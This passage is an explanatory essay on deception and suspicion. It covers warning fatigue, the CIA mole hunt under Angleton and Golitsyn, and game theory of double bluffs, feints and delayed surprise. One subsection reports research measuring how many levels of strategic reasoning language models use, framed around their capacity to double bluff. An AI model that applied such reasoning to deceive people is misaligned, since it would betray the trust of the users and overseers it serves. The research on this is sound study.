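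Habituation to computer warnings is easier to study, because researchers can control what people see. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's attention over a working week. Attention to repeated warnings declined but partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week trial on mobile phones, people obeyed the warnings less often over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

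False alarms seem to wear down air traffic controllers much less. Their computers alert them when two aircraft are about to come too close together. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 of these alerts from several American control centres and found that 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

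This is probably because the controllers could see the aircraft on their own displays and didn't have to rely on the alarm. Commanders who receive a warning from a secret source usually can't check it themselves, so their trust in the source matters much more. This may be why the cry-wolf effect is strong in some settings and barely detectable in others.

### False alarms that do little harm

A false alarm doesn't have to damage trust if people learn a good reason for it. In the earlier example, four false alarms lowered the chance that the next warning was true from 28% to 8%, because they were evidence that the office was poor. If the commander learns that the enemy had planned all four attacks and then postponed them, the alarms are no evidence against the office. Grabo recommended teaching analysts and decision makers how often attacks are postponed, so that a delay would not lead them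 to relax.

Telling people how uncertain a warning is may help as well. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), people used temperature forecasts and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt icy roads. They followed the advice less when it produced more false alarms, but the effect was modest, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Giving them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. Grabo objected to constant worst-case warnings for a related reason. An office that presents every danger as likely will lose credibility, but one that reports a 10% chance of disaster can be right even though the disaster usually doesn't happen.

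An explanation can also do harm if it makes the signal itself seem innocent. People who learn that the troops were only on exercise, or that the noise on the radar was only the weather, have a reason to ignore the same signal next time. Learning that an attack was postponed gives them no such reason, because the danger remains. Egypt supplied an innocent explanation in 1973, and according to the US Army manual, the British radar operators found one for themselves.

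## What did suspicion of its own sources cost the CIA?

In the 1960s some CIA officers made the opposite mistake to the British radar operators. They suspected almost every Soviet who offered to help them, and came to distrust several of the agency's best sources.

The central figure was James Angleton, who from 1954 to 1974 ran the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff, whose job was to protect the agency from enemy spies and planted informants. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) is an internal history of the affair that the CIA released in 2019. It relies mostly on studies by officers who had worked with Angleton or on Soviet operations, some of whom had been on the winning side of the dispute. *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014) gives Angleton's defenders more room because it collects the talks from a 2012 conference where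 both sides spoke.

### Why Angleton expected deception

Angleton began his career during the Second World War in the OSS, the CIA's predecessor. In London, at 26, he learned about the Double Cross system, in which the British caught nearly all the German agents in Britain and turned many of them against Germany. He later spoke often of this success and of the codebreaking that let the British check whether the Germans believed them. He concluded that a large deception needs this kind of feedback.

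He also knew that the Soviets had done something similar. In the 1920s the Cheka, a forerunner of the KGB, controlled a supposed monarchist underground called the Trust. Opponents of the Bolsheviks rallied to it and Western intelligence services supported it, until the Cheka arrested its leaders. From 1948 to 1952 Poland's communist intelligence service, with KGB help, used the same deception with WiN, a resistance organisation that the Americans and British were backing. David Robarge, the CIA's chief historian, told the 2012 conference that the embarrassment over WiN led almost directly to the creation of Angleton's staff.

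Kim Philby represented MI6 in Washington from 1949 to 1951 while spying for Moscow. CIA records show that he visited the agency 113 times in those years and met Angleton on 22 of the visits, often before a long lunch. Philby fled to Moscow in 1963. By then, decoded Soviet messages had indicated that Moscow once had about 300 sources of various kinds inside the American government.

Angleton therefore had good reason to take deception seriously, but his examples were poor evidence of what the KGB could do in the 1960s. The Cambridge historian Christopher Andrew pointed out at the conference that MI5 and MI6 together had fewer than 100 officers when the Trust deceived them, while the Soviet service employed more than 100,000 people. The KGB of Angleton's time also made many mistakes. Golitsyn, the defector who did the most to convince Angleton of the KGB's brilliance, reported that the KGB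 had sacked or demoted at least 17 officers after one of its assassins defected.

### Golitsyn and the "Master Plan"

Anatoliy Golitsyn was a mid-level KGB officer who defected in Helsinki in December 1961. He knew of one Soviet agent, codenamed Sasha, who had worked for the CIA in Germany. At first he said he knew of no others in the agency, and he once ruled out the KGB having anyone there at the level of a country desk.

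Golitsyn's claims soon grew. In August 1962 he told the officers questioning him that the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China was real. One of them speculated that it might be sophisticated disinformation, and not long afterwards Golitsyn was saying so himself. That December he told the CIA's director, John McCone, that the Cuban missile crisis had also been a deception. He later said the same of the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956.

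Angleton's staff took over the case in 1963, and he and Golitsyn developed a theory that they called the Master Plan and their opponents later called the Monster Plot. According to Royden, the argument ran roughly as follows. The KGB was deceiving the West on a huge scale. It could not do this without feedback, so it must have moles, meaning long-term spies, inside the CIA. The moles would tell Moscow about any Soviet the CIA recruited, and the KGB would then take control of that person. The CIA's Soviet sources must therefore be plants, and the plants were evidence that the KGB was deceiving the West on a huge scale.

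Parts of this argument were plausible. The British had needed feedback to run Double Cross, and a mole in the right office could betray every new recruit. But the argument was circular, and nobody had found the moles.

### The confinement of Yuri Nosenko

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB captain, approached the Americans in Geneva in June 1962. He said he needed about $250 to replace missing money, and in return gave information that exposed William Vassall, a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty. A CIA cable reported that Nosenko had "conclusively proved his bona fides". Angleton had Nosenko's reports passed almost immediately to Golitsyn, who suggested that the KGB had sent Nosenko to draw attention away from Golitsyn's own leads.

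Nosenko defected in January 1964, two months after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had been responsible for the KGB's handling of Lee Harvey Oswald, the accused assassin, when Oswald lived in the Soviet Union. He also said the KGB had never recruited Oswald. If Nosenko was a plant, the KGB might have sent him to hide Soviet involvement in the assassination.

Angleton and Golitsyn had another reason for doubting Nosenko. The Soviets had caught and executed Petr Popov, a military intelligence officer who spied for the CIA, and they believed a mole had betrayed him. They reasoned that the same mole would have reported Nosenko's first meeting with the CIA, so the KGB would not have let Nosenko travel abroad again unless it controlled him. This reasoning depended on a mole whose existence they had only inferred.

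In April 1964 the CIA gave Nosenko a polygraph test. The examiner later said he had been told beforehand that Nosenko was a plant and that the purpose of the test was to break his story. The CIA accused Nosenko of deception in every answer, but when reviewers examined the charts years later, they found no sign of deception on several key questions. He had lied about his rank and some other minor matters. Other apparent lies came from bad translation.

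The CIA confined Nosenko for more than three years, much of that time in near-total isolation. Some critics blame Angleton for this, but Robarge said that Angleton neither ordered the confinement nor had the authority to. The agency's Soviet division was formally in charge of Nosenko, and Richard Helms, then head of the CIA's secret operations, later said that he and McCone had approved the confinement.

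In December 1965 Leonard McCoy, an officer in the Soviet division, wrote a 31-page paper arguing that Nosenko was genuine. He compared Nosenko's detailed information with Golitsyn's vaguer leads. David Murphy, who headed the division, rejected the paper, and in April 1967 McCoy bypassed him and went to Helms, who by then was director. That October the CIA's Office of Security took charge of Nosenko and ended his solitary confinement. It questioned him again and concluded in October 1968 that he was who he claimed to be and that the KGB had not sent him. By its count he had supplied information on about 2,000 KGB officers and 300 of the KGB's agents or contacts.

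Angleton still disagreed. In January 1969 he argued that accepting Nosenko would mean repudiating Golitsyn, whom he called "a proven reliable KGB source".

### How the theory survived contrary evidence

Other Soviet sources said that Nosenko was genuine, but believers in the Master Plan counted anyone who vouched for him as another plant. Since Golitsyn was the only KGB defector who said Nosenko was not genuine, they concluded that Golitsyn was the only one telling the truth.

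Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Nosenko is a plant. Three later sources vouch for him, but the analyst thinks each has a 50% chance of being a plant too. A planted source would always vouch for Nosenko, while an honest one would do so only if he were genuine. If the three sources are independent, the chance that Nosenko is a plant should fall from 80% to 33%, so even an analyst who distrusts half of all sources should conclude that he is probably genuine.

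A believer in the Master Plan could fairly object that the three sources were not independent, because a single KGB department might have sent them all. If they are either all honest or all planted, they count as one witness, and the chance falls only from 80% to 67%. It stays at 80% only if the analyst assumes that sources would vouch for Nosenko just as readily whether he was genuine or planted, in which case no number of additional witnesses would lower it.

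Believers in the great deception also treated ignorance of it as a sign of guilt. Golitsyn thought it suspicious that Nosenko had never heard of it, and he said the same of later defectors. As Royden told the conference, officers at their level would almost certainly not have known about such a secret operation even if it existed. Their ignorance was therefore very weak evidence for either side.

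Heuer, who later described five approaches to judging Nosenko, warned that an assumption of deception is very hard to disprove. *The CIA's Counter-Intelligence Conundrum* (Dylan, Gioe and Goodman, 2020) makes a similar point about counterintelligence in general, where people can read the same facts in opposite ways depending on their starting assumption. Golitsyn continued to assume deception even after the Cold War. When a coup in Moscow collapsed in August 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved, he called both the coup and its failure a deception.

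### The search for moles

In October 1964 Golitsyn named five CIA employees as Soviet agents and said there might be as many as 30. The next month the CIA and the FBI began a joint investigation called HONETOL. The FBI withdrew in February 1965, and that July it broke off all contact with Golitsyn.

One of the five, Igor Orlov, really had been a Soviet agent. He was the man codenamed Sasha, and he had worked for the CIA on contract in Germany. But he had left the agency in 1961, before Golitsyn defected. Robarge said the CIA had dismissed him for apparent incompetence because his cases kept going wrong.

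Golitsyn knew about Sasha from his time in the KGB. He got the other names by reading CIA files and reasoning about how the KGB usually worked, and the FBI dismissed all of them. For example, he said he was certain about Richard Kovich, but nobody ever found evidence against Kovich.

Peter Karlow had already lost his job because of the search for Sasha. Golitsyn remembered that Sasha's surname began with K and ended in "ski". From a list of CIA staff with Slavic names, he picked out Klibanski, Karlow's birth name. The FBI investigated and decided in 1963 that Karlow was not Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway.

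Kovich kept his job, but his career stalled. The CIA sent Paul Garbler, who had been its first station chief in Moscow, to Trinidad. According to Royden, investigators reportedly reviewed the files of "scores" of officers. The journalist David Wise, who interviewed many of them, told the conference that Congress passed two laws to compensate the victims. The first, in 1981, covered Kovich and Garbler. The second awarded Karlow $500,000, after he had spent 26 years trying to clear his name.

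Even officers who believed in the Master Plan came under suspicion. Murphy had supported the case against Nosenko, and in 1967 his division produced a 125-page study of Soviet provocations. Golitsyn suspected him too, apparently partly because Murphy had refused to show him some files. Angleton's own staff cleared Murphy in 1970, but Angleton still distrusted him and told the head of French intelligence that Murphy, by then the CIA's station chief in Paris, was a Soviet agent. Eventually one of Angleton's staff, Clare Edward Petty, concluded that Angleton himself was the mole and had started the hunt to sabotage the agency. Other officers reviewed Petty's case and did not believe it.

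### Sources lost and sources never found

Angleton came to doubt each of the sources below, all of whom the CIA now regards as genuine.

| Source | What he supplied | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Michal Goleniewski, Polish intelligence | Leads to Soviet spies in British and West German intelligence | Defected in 1961 |
| Oleg Penkovsky, Soviet military intelligence | Information on Soviet intentions during the Berlin and Cuban crises | The Soviets executed him in 1963 |
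| Alexandr Cherepanov, formerly of the KGB | About 100 pages of KGB documents | The KGB executed him, according to Nosenko |
| Dmitri Polyakov, Soviet military intelligence | Highly productive reporting over many years, beginning in 1962 | The Soviets executed him after Ames and Hanssen betrayed him |
| Aleksey Kulak, KGB | Reports to the FBI during two postings in New York | Reportedly died of natural causes around 1986 |

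These doubts did less damage than one might expect. American leaders had Penkovsky's reports during the Cuban missile crisis, and Angleton turned against Penkovsky only after Golitsyn had read the British files on the case in 1963. The CIA went on working with Polyakov for years despite Angleton's objections. Doubt still put sources at risk, because people who thought a source was a plant had less reason to keep his identity secret. Memos that Royden read imply that Angleton may have leaked information about Polyakov to the press.

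Suspicion did more harm to Cherepanov. In November 1963 he gave his documents to an American couple visiting Moscow, who took them to the US embassy. The diplomat in charge thought the documents were a Soviet provocation and had them returned to the Soviet foreign ministry, though the CIA's station chief photographed them first. Nosenko said that the KGB then identified, arrested and executed Cherepanov. Angleton was not responsible for the diplomat's mistake, but he and Golitsyn interpreted the episode as a failed KGB attempt to plant false documents, and concluded that the KGB had sent Nosenko to try again.

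The CIA's suspicion may have done the most damage by keeping it from recruiting new sources. Veterans told Royden that the belief in moles had paralysed Soviet operations, because any new recruit would seem compromised from the start. Tennent Bagley, deputy head of the Soviet division and a friend of Angleton, called this claim "pure invention". Burton Gerber, who worked on Eastern Europe at the time, said the paralysis was real but limited to Soviet operations. Robarge found from internal records that the Soviet division became less active but kept working, and that its activity picked up again around 1970.

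The historian John Prados said the CIA developed no significant Soviet sources between 1960 and 1975, and at least ten in the following decade. The first figure is too low, since Penkovsky began working for the CIA and MI6 during the earlier period. Recruitment may also have improved for reasons unrelated to Angleton. Still, the difference is large, and it fits the accounts of Gerber and the other veterans. Recruitment of Soviet sources probably slowed seriously during the 1960s, but it is unlikely to have stopped completely across the agency.

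### Did the KGB arrange it?

Royden concluded that Golitsyn was a genuine defector who exaggerated to get special treatment. Neither Royden nor most of the other speakers at the conference thought the KGB had designed the affair, though if it had wanted to cripple the CIA, it might have sent someone very like Golitsyn.

The KGB's known behaviour also suggests that it had no plan to spread suspicion. While Ames was spying inside the CIA, the KGB ran a few small deceptions to persuade the agency that it was losing its agents for some other reason. The KGB wanted the CIA to be less suspicious because it had a real mole to protect.

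Soviet intelligence also distrusted its own genuine sources. In 1943 Elena Modrzhinskaya, a Soviet counterintelligence analyst, persuaded her superiors that Philby and the four other members of his spy ring were really working for Britain. Andrew said that Moscow believed this for almost two years and sent an eight-man team to London to follow them, hoping to catch them with their British controllers. No such controllers existed, so Moscow wasted officers on watching some of the best spies in its history.

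### An informant who gained from accusing others

Golitsyn benefited from each accusation he made. He had asked for $10 million to fight the KGB, for meetings with President Kennedy, and for complete access to the relevant CIA files. He never met Kennedy, but he saw McCone 11 times. The more moles he alleged, the stronger his argument for seeing more files, and the files gave him more names. He also had a reason to discredit other defectors, because anyone who knew as much as he did about the KGB could contradict him.

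This does not prove that he was lying. He may have believed what he said, and the Sasha lead showed that he had real information. But because that lead had succeeded, the CIA made the mistake of also trusting accusations that he had only worked out for himself.

Royden suggests that Golitsyn's claims about moles and deception may have come from Angleton's own beliefs. If so, Angleton was hearing his own ideas repeated and mistaking them for an insider's confirmation. Royden presents this as speculation, but there is some evidence for it. Golitsyn at first denied knowing of any mole besides Sasha, and he changed his mind about China after an American officer suggested the new view to him. Bagley insisted that Angleton did not get his belief in KGB moles from Golitsyn, which is compatible with Golitsyn having got it from Angleton.

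But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Golitsyn described a vast Soviet deception to McCone in December 1962, months before Angleton's staff took full control of his case. His account also had some basis in fact, since the head of the KGB had announced a campaign of political disinformation against the West in 1959, and another source had independently reported something similar.

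### The case for Angleton's suspicion

Bagley, who had questioned Nosenko in Geneva in 1962, never accepted that he was genuine. Bagley told the conference that a retired KGB general had since described being invited to help run the operation. Royden replied that former KGB officers in Moscow had not been honest sources on such matters. Oleg Kalugin, who once ran the KGB's foreign counterintelligence, remembered the defection as an unequalled scandal and said the KGB had recalled him and others from the United States because of it. Andrew added that the KGB put Nosenko near the top of a list of traitors to assassinate.

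Kalugin's word alone is no better than the general's. The recalls and the assassination list are stronger evidence, because it would have been odd for the KGB to disrupt its own work and plan to kill a man it had sent. Robarge also thought Nosenko was probably genuine, but he was less convinced by the 1968 investigation that reached the same conclusion. By then Nosenko had learned what he ought to say, and Robarge thought the investigators had shown only that nobody could prove he was a plant.

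Bagley's claim that the CIA later became too trusting is better supported. After Angleton left in 1974, his successors tried not to repeat his excesses, and ambitious officers avoided counterintelligence. The CIA's inspector general later complained of an "Angleton syndrome" that had hampered the search for Ames. In the mid-1980s the Soviets arrested the CIA's sources inside Soviet intelligence, but the FBI did not arrest Ames until 1994.

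In 1987 a Cuban defector revealed that the CIA's agents in Cuba were working for the Cuban government. Bagley blamed this on the CIA's trusting attitude in the years after Angleton. Robarge counted it among Angleton's failures, along with East Germany, where all but one of the CIA's agents had been doubles from the start. He argued that Angleton concentrated so heavily on the KGB that he neglected other services that were doing serious damage. Both explanations may be right, since the CIA's attitude changed while it was running these operations. On Robarge's account, though, the CIA of the 1960s was very suspicious, but not suspicious enough of Cuba and East Germany.

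Something similar happened in the search for Hanssen. The journalist Ronald Kessler, who interviewed the FBI's lead investigator, said that the bureau left Hanssen off its list of people it thought had access to the betrayed secrets. It settled on Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer, as its suspect. When Kelley passed a polygraph test, the investigator took this as a sign that he was an exceptionally good spy. A Russian intelligence officer finally exposed Hanssen, and the FBI paid him a package worth $7 million.

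## When does a double bluff work?

A double bluff is telling the truth in order to be disbelieved. It takes planning, whereas the KGB probably didn't plan the suspicion that hurt the CIA in the 1960s.

In the lecture *Deceived while Rational*, the economist Vincent Crawford (2019) retells an episode from *Three Kingdoms*, a Chinese historical novel. The defeated general Cao Cao could flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waited in ambush on the Huarong Road and lit campfires there. Cao Cao assumed the fires were a trick, took the Huarong Road and walked into the ambush.

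If Cao Cao had taken the fires as a sign of enemy troops, he would have escaped. Kongming's plan worked only because he correctly predicted how Cao Cao would respond.

### A game with two sites

Suppose an attacker can strike a northern or a southern site, and the defender can guard only one. The attacker first displays troops at one site, which uses no resources, and then strikes either site. The attack succeeds if the defender is guarding the wrong site.

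Let q be the probability that the defender guards the site without a display. An attacker who tells the truth by striking the displayed site succeeds with probability q, and one who strikes the other site succeeds with probability 1−q. An attacker who knows q can therefore succeed with probability q or 1−q, whichever is larger. This is lowest, at one half, when q is one half, so the defender can do no better than toss a coin.

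A suspicious defender who reverses the display 80% of the time will lose 80% of the time to an attacker who shows the truth, just as a defender who believes the display 80% of the time will lose 80% of the time to an attacker who lies.

Reversing the display beats tossing a coin whenever the attacker lies more than half the time. For example, if the attacker always lies, a defender who reverses the display 80% of the time loses only 20% of the time. But the attacker may notice the habit and start telling the truth.

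### Adding a report the attacker can't control

If the defender also has a scout who names the right site 70% of the time and whom the attacker can't influence, the defender can follow the scout and ignore the display. The defender then loses only 30% of the time, whatever the attacker does.

| Defender's rule | Attacks that succeed if the display is true | Attacks that succeed if the display is false |
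|---|---|---|
| Believe the display 80% of the time | 20% | 80% |
| Reverse the display 80% of the time | 80% | 20% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Follow the scout | 30% | 30% |
| Follow the scout only when the scout contradicts the display, otherwise toss a coin | 65% | 15% |

A defender who dismisses the scout's report as planted loses this protection and can do no better than a coin toss against a clever attacker. Trusting good evidence selectively is even worse than ignoring it. The defender in the last row trusts the scout's reports of a trick but suspects that the attacker planted any report that agrees with the display, so an attacker who shows the truth wins 65% of the time.

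The attacker might really control the scout, in which case following the scout's report always leads to defeat. If the chance of this is c, a defender who follows the report loses with probability 0.3 + 0.7c, which is better than a coin toss as long as c is below about 29%. The defender can therefore seriously doubt the scout and still be right to follow the report, but not if there is an even chance that the scout works for the attacker.

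### What a target can always secure

The two-site game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a value, which is the average result each side can guarantee however well the other plays. The value of the two-site game is a 50% success rate for the attacker without the scout and 30% with it.

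Letting the attacker send free messages doesn't change the value of the game, because the target can always ignore them. The attacker can push the target below this guaranteed result only if the target responds predictably or holds a wrong belief about the game.

Crawford explains that such messages carry no information when both sides play perfectly, because a message that helped the target would hurt the sender, who would do better to stop sending it. Economists call this outcome an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone.

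A defender who ignores the display may still need to guard one side more often than the other. If a successful attack in the north is worth twice as much as one in the south, the defender should guard the north two-thirds of the time. If the defender tossed a fair coin instead, the attacker would do best to strike the north every time.

The guarantee also depends on the defender knowing which attacks are possible. The US Army manual describes an attacker who might persuade the defender that a third site could be attacked. A defender who then guards all three equally often will be in the wrong place two-thirds of the time instead of half. Randomising doesn't help here, because the defender is wrong about which sites are at risk.

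Adding more fake targets can backfire. According to the manual, the planners of the Sicily deception dropped several of their threats because so many would have been hard to believe. They also worried that Sicily would stand out as almost the only place they hadn't threatened.

### "They think that I think"

People usually decide such things by trying to work out what the other side expects, rather than by tossing a coin. Economists sort this reasoning into levels. In the two-site game, a level-0 defender believes the display. A level-1 attacker expects this and lies, so a level-2 defender assumes the opposite of what the display shows. A level-3 attacker expects this and tells the truth, which is a double bluff. Crawford suggests that Cao Cao was at level 2 and Kongming at level 3.

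A double bluff works only if the deceiver knows how far the target will reason, and reasoning further is not always better. Kongming's campfires would have failed against a level-0 general, who would have seen the smoke and taken the other road, and against a level-4 general, who would have expected a double bluff.

A single action often doesn't reveal a player's level of reasoning. In the two-site game, an honest attacker and a level-3 attacker both tell the truth, and a level-0 defender guards the same site as a level-4 defender. Even after seeing a defender guard the right site once, the attacker wouldn't know whether the same trick would work next time.

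The deceiver may also misread the target's response. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies learned from decoded messages that German troops were staying in Norway, and concluded that their fake threat to Norway was working. According to the Army manual, however, Hitler kept the troops there because he thought of Norway as his "zone of destiny".

### Naive and sophisticated players

A double bluff can work when the deceiver knows which kinds of target are common but not the level of an individual target. Suppose that out of 100 defenders, 50 reverse the display, 30 believe it and 20 toss a coin. An attacker who double bluffs by telling the truth will beat 60 of them on average, compared with 40 for one who lies, because reversers outnumber believers.

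Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, built a model on this idea in which some attackers and defenders are naive and stop at a fixed level of reasoning. Others are sophisticated, meaning they know how common each kind of player is and choose the best response to the mixture.

If sophisticated players are common, the messages don't affect the result. If they are rare, a sophisticated attacker sends whichever message, true or false, fools the most common kind of naive defender. The attacker then strikes the less valuable site, as the Allies did at Normandy.

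A sophisticated defender may understand the trick and still lose to this attacker. Because the defender knows that most attackers who send that message are naive, it guards against them and accepts an occasional loss to a sophisticated one. A target can therefore be deceived without having reasoned badly.

The model shows how a double bluff could succeed, but famous examples are poor tests of it. Crawford says the Germans may have believed the fake army opposite Calais, or may have reversed its message "one too many times". They would have defended Calais either way, so we can't infer their reasoning from their choice. We can also easily pick levels of reasoning that explain a story when we already know how it ended.

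### How many levels people use

Researchers can measure levels better with games designed for the purpose. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a version of the "11–20 game" in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The obvious request is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on.

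Some researchers have people play games in teams and study the messages between teammates. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives examples from a game with rearranged boxes, where a player wins by picking the box just left of the opponent's. The box to the left of 20 contains 11. A level-1 player wrote, "They will all go for 20. So, we should do 11." A level-2 player expected everyone to think of 11 and wanted to go one box further.

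In another common test, each person in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should guess 33, and someone who expects guesses of 33 should guess 22. If all the players reasoned perfectly and knew that the others did too, they would guess 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people's first guesses cluster near 37, which suggests one or two steps of reasoning. If the average is 37, the winning number is about 25, so a perfect reasoner who guessed 0 would probably lose.

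Other games give similar results. Crawford describes a betting experiment in which three steps of reasoning would show that nobody should bet. About half the participants bet anyway. The researchers found groups who seemed to use one, two or three steps, and another group whose choices made little sense.

If most people use only one to three levels, some targets will be at the level where a double bluff works, but a deceiver can easily overestimate how many. *Deception through telling the truth* (Sutter, 2007) describes an experiment with 285 pairs of people. In each pair, the sender knew which of two options would pay the receiver more and told the receiver, truthfully or not, which one it was. The sender always earned more if the receiver chose the option that was worse for the receiver.

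Between 25% and 32% of senders, depending on the sums at stake, told the truth and expected the receiver to disbelieve it. Receivers followed the message 72% of the time, so this double bluff would have got senders their preferred option about 28% of the time, compared with about 72% for a lie.

Some of these senders may just have disliked lying. But Sutter also filmed teams discussing what to send, and found that most teams who told the truth did so to deceive. We can't learn from the experiment how often double bluffs work on suspicious people, because the receivers didn't know what the sender stood to gain and so had little reason to expect a lie.

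### How many levels language models use

Language models can follow much longer chains of reasoning if someone tells them where to stop. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four models in four games against opponents that reasoned up to nine levels deep. They designed the games so that each level, up to at least the ninth, led to a different move. Three of the models chose exactly the right move 71% to 93% of the time when given a description of the opponent's level. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so only 41% to 54% of the time, mostly because it stopped one level short.

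The models did much worse in most of the games when they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves. Even when those moves were fairly consistent, accuracy ranged from 81–91% in a version of the 11–20 game to less than 3% in a bargaining game. In an auction game it was 10–18%, although most wrong answers were only one level off.

Some of the models' errors resembled Cao Cao's. When the opponent wasn't thinking strategically at all, the models often predicted its move correctly but then reasoned several steps too far and chose the wrong response. For a double bluff, inferring the target's level of reasoning is the harder and more important skill, because a deceiver is seldom told that level.

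Teo studied older, smaller models from the Qwen 2.5 family and found that they kept to one level instead of adjusting as a game went on. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, people gradually contributed less over ten rounds, while the models' contributions held steady or rose. A model like this would be a poor double bluffer, but anyone who had worked out its habits could also easily exploit it.

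These results may understate what the best models can do, because none of the models in either study was among the strongest available by late 2026. Teo also cites a 2025 study in which leading models guessed about 18 in the two-thirds game, much lower than people do. That shows deeper reasoning, but 18 would be too low to win against a typical group of people.

### Feints that cost something

The display in the two-site game used no resources, but a real feint uses up troops, money or time. In the 1870s a group of American oil producers planned a 110-mile pipeline to get around Standard Oil, which controlled most of the transport and refining of oil in Pennsylvania. They ran fake surveys so that Standard Oil wouldn't know which route to block. The pipeline opened in May 1879 and surprised Standard Oil.

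*Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) uses this case to introduce a model in which an attacker divides a fixed force between two sites, so each soldier sent to the fake target leaves one fewer for the real one. The defender sees only an imperfect sign of which site is getting the larger force.

In equilibrium, the defender always sends more troops to the site this sign indicates, despite knowing that it may be a feint. If the defender ignored the sign, the attacker would have no reason to waste troops on a feint, and the sign would then point to the real target.

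The best feint depends on how clear the sign is. If the sign is unreliable, a small feint is enough to confuse the defender, so the attacker always sends a small part of the force to the fake target and the rest to the real one. If the sign is clear, a small feint fails because the defender can see where most of the troops are. The attacker then chooses at random between sending everything to the real target and sending more than half to the fake one.

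Suppose each side has an army of 100,000 and only one of two sites really matters. If the sign is almost useless, the defender splits its army evenly between the sites. The attacker sends nearly all its troops to the real target and outnumbers the defender there by about 50,000.

If the sign is almost perfect, the defender sends 75,000 troops to the site it indicates and 25,000 to the other. An attacker who sends everyone to the real target outnumbers the defender there by 25,000. An attacker who sends slightly more than half the army to the fake target has almost 50,000 troops at the real one against 25,000 defenders, which is nearly the same advantage.

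The attacker does worst when the sign is moderately clear. If the chance that the sign points to a site equals the share of the army there, the attacker gains no advantage. Making the sign clearer than this helps the attacker, who then needs only a slight majority of troops at the fake target to produce a convincing false sign. The defender can see very accurately where the larger force is, but still has to guess where the decisive attack will come.

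This result depends on a sign that shows only which force is larger. A defender who could see exactly how many troops were at each site would notice that the attacker had split the army.

### When interests partly agree

Ignoring a deceiver's messages is safe when the two sides' interests completely conflict, but it can do harm if the source might be honest. Suppose a messenger tells the defender which of two sites the enemy will attack. There is a 90% chance that the messenger is an ally who knows the answer and tells the truth, and a 10% chance that the messenger works for the enemy. A defender who believes the message will lose at most 10% of the time. One who ignores it and tosses a coin will lose half the time, and one who always defends the other site will lose at least 90% of the time.

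Many sources share some of their target's interests but not all. A stock analyst may want clients to do well but also want them to buy shares in a company that might hire the analyst's bank. Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such a source can still convey some information in equilibrium, though only vaguely. Clients might believe the analyst about whether a share belongs in the top or bottom half of the market, but not about its exact rating. The source can convey more information the closer its interests are to the target's, and none if they are far enough apart.

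Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) that tested this. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a number to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver earned most by matching the true number. The sender earned most if the receiver chose the true number, one higher or two higher, depending on the version of the game.

When their interests matched, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When senders wanted receivers to choose a number two higher than the true one, the theory predicted that the messages would be worthless and receivers would always choose 3. But although senders exaggerated, their messages still revealed some of the truth, and receivers believed them more than they should have.

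Receivers could have done better by discounting the messages more, but discounting too much is also a mistake. If a sender exaggerates by reporting a 3 as a 4, a receiver who believes the message will guess one too high, and one who subtracts two will guess one too low.

### Staying honest until the stakes are high

A deceiver may also tell the truth now to be believed later. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) studies how long to save a means of surprise, such as a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon. Because using it risks revealing it, he argues that the best rule is usually to wait until the stakes pass some threshold.

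Axelrod illustrates this with a dice game, and the following rules reproduce his figures. On each roll, the player either loses the number rolled in dollars or uses a trick that wins twice that amount. The trick works only once, and using it ends the game. Using it on the first roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a 3 or higher earns the most, $8.25 on average. Waiting for a 6 loses $3 on average, because the player loses too much in the meantime.

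Rare but very high stakes make it worth waiting longer. If the 6 on the die becomes a 60, the best plan is to wait for it, which earns $105 on average. The player lets an average of five rolls pass before it comes up, and during those rolls an observer couldn't distinguish this player from someone with no trick to use.

A good record when little is at stake may therefore be almost no guide to what a source will do when the stakes are high. Crawford describes a 1985 model by Sobel in which a friend always tells the truth, while an enemy tells the truth until something is important enough to lie about. Axelrod warned that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions when the stakes become large. He also thought that better ways of observing an opponent might increase the potential for surprise. This could happen if the target collects more evidence of ordinary behaviour and becomes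 too sure that it will continue.

Some agents with honest records are in fact honest, and waiting also has disadvantages for a deceiver. During the Second World War, the British delayed using chaff, a material dropped from aircraft to confuse radar, because they feared that the Germans might use it too and Britain had no effective defence against it. The Army manual argues that people often exaggerate the risk that a trick will stop working once an enemy has seen it, and chaff kept working for decades.

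A target can sometimes reduce the incentive to wait. Axelrod suggested designing treaties so that the stakes stay about the same at every stage, as when two armies withdraw a few units at a time. Breaking the treaty would then never bring an unusually large gain.

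## Do suspicious people catch more lies?

In Crawford's games, a target can't distinguish true messages and false ones from the message alone. People who watch someone speak usually think they can do better, and a warning to expect lies seems likely to help them. Heuer cited no experiments comparing warned and unwarned people, but psychologists have since run several.

### How well people detect lies

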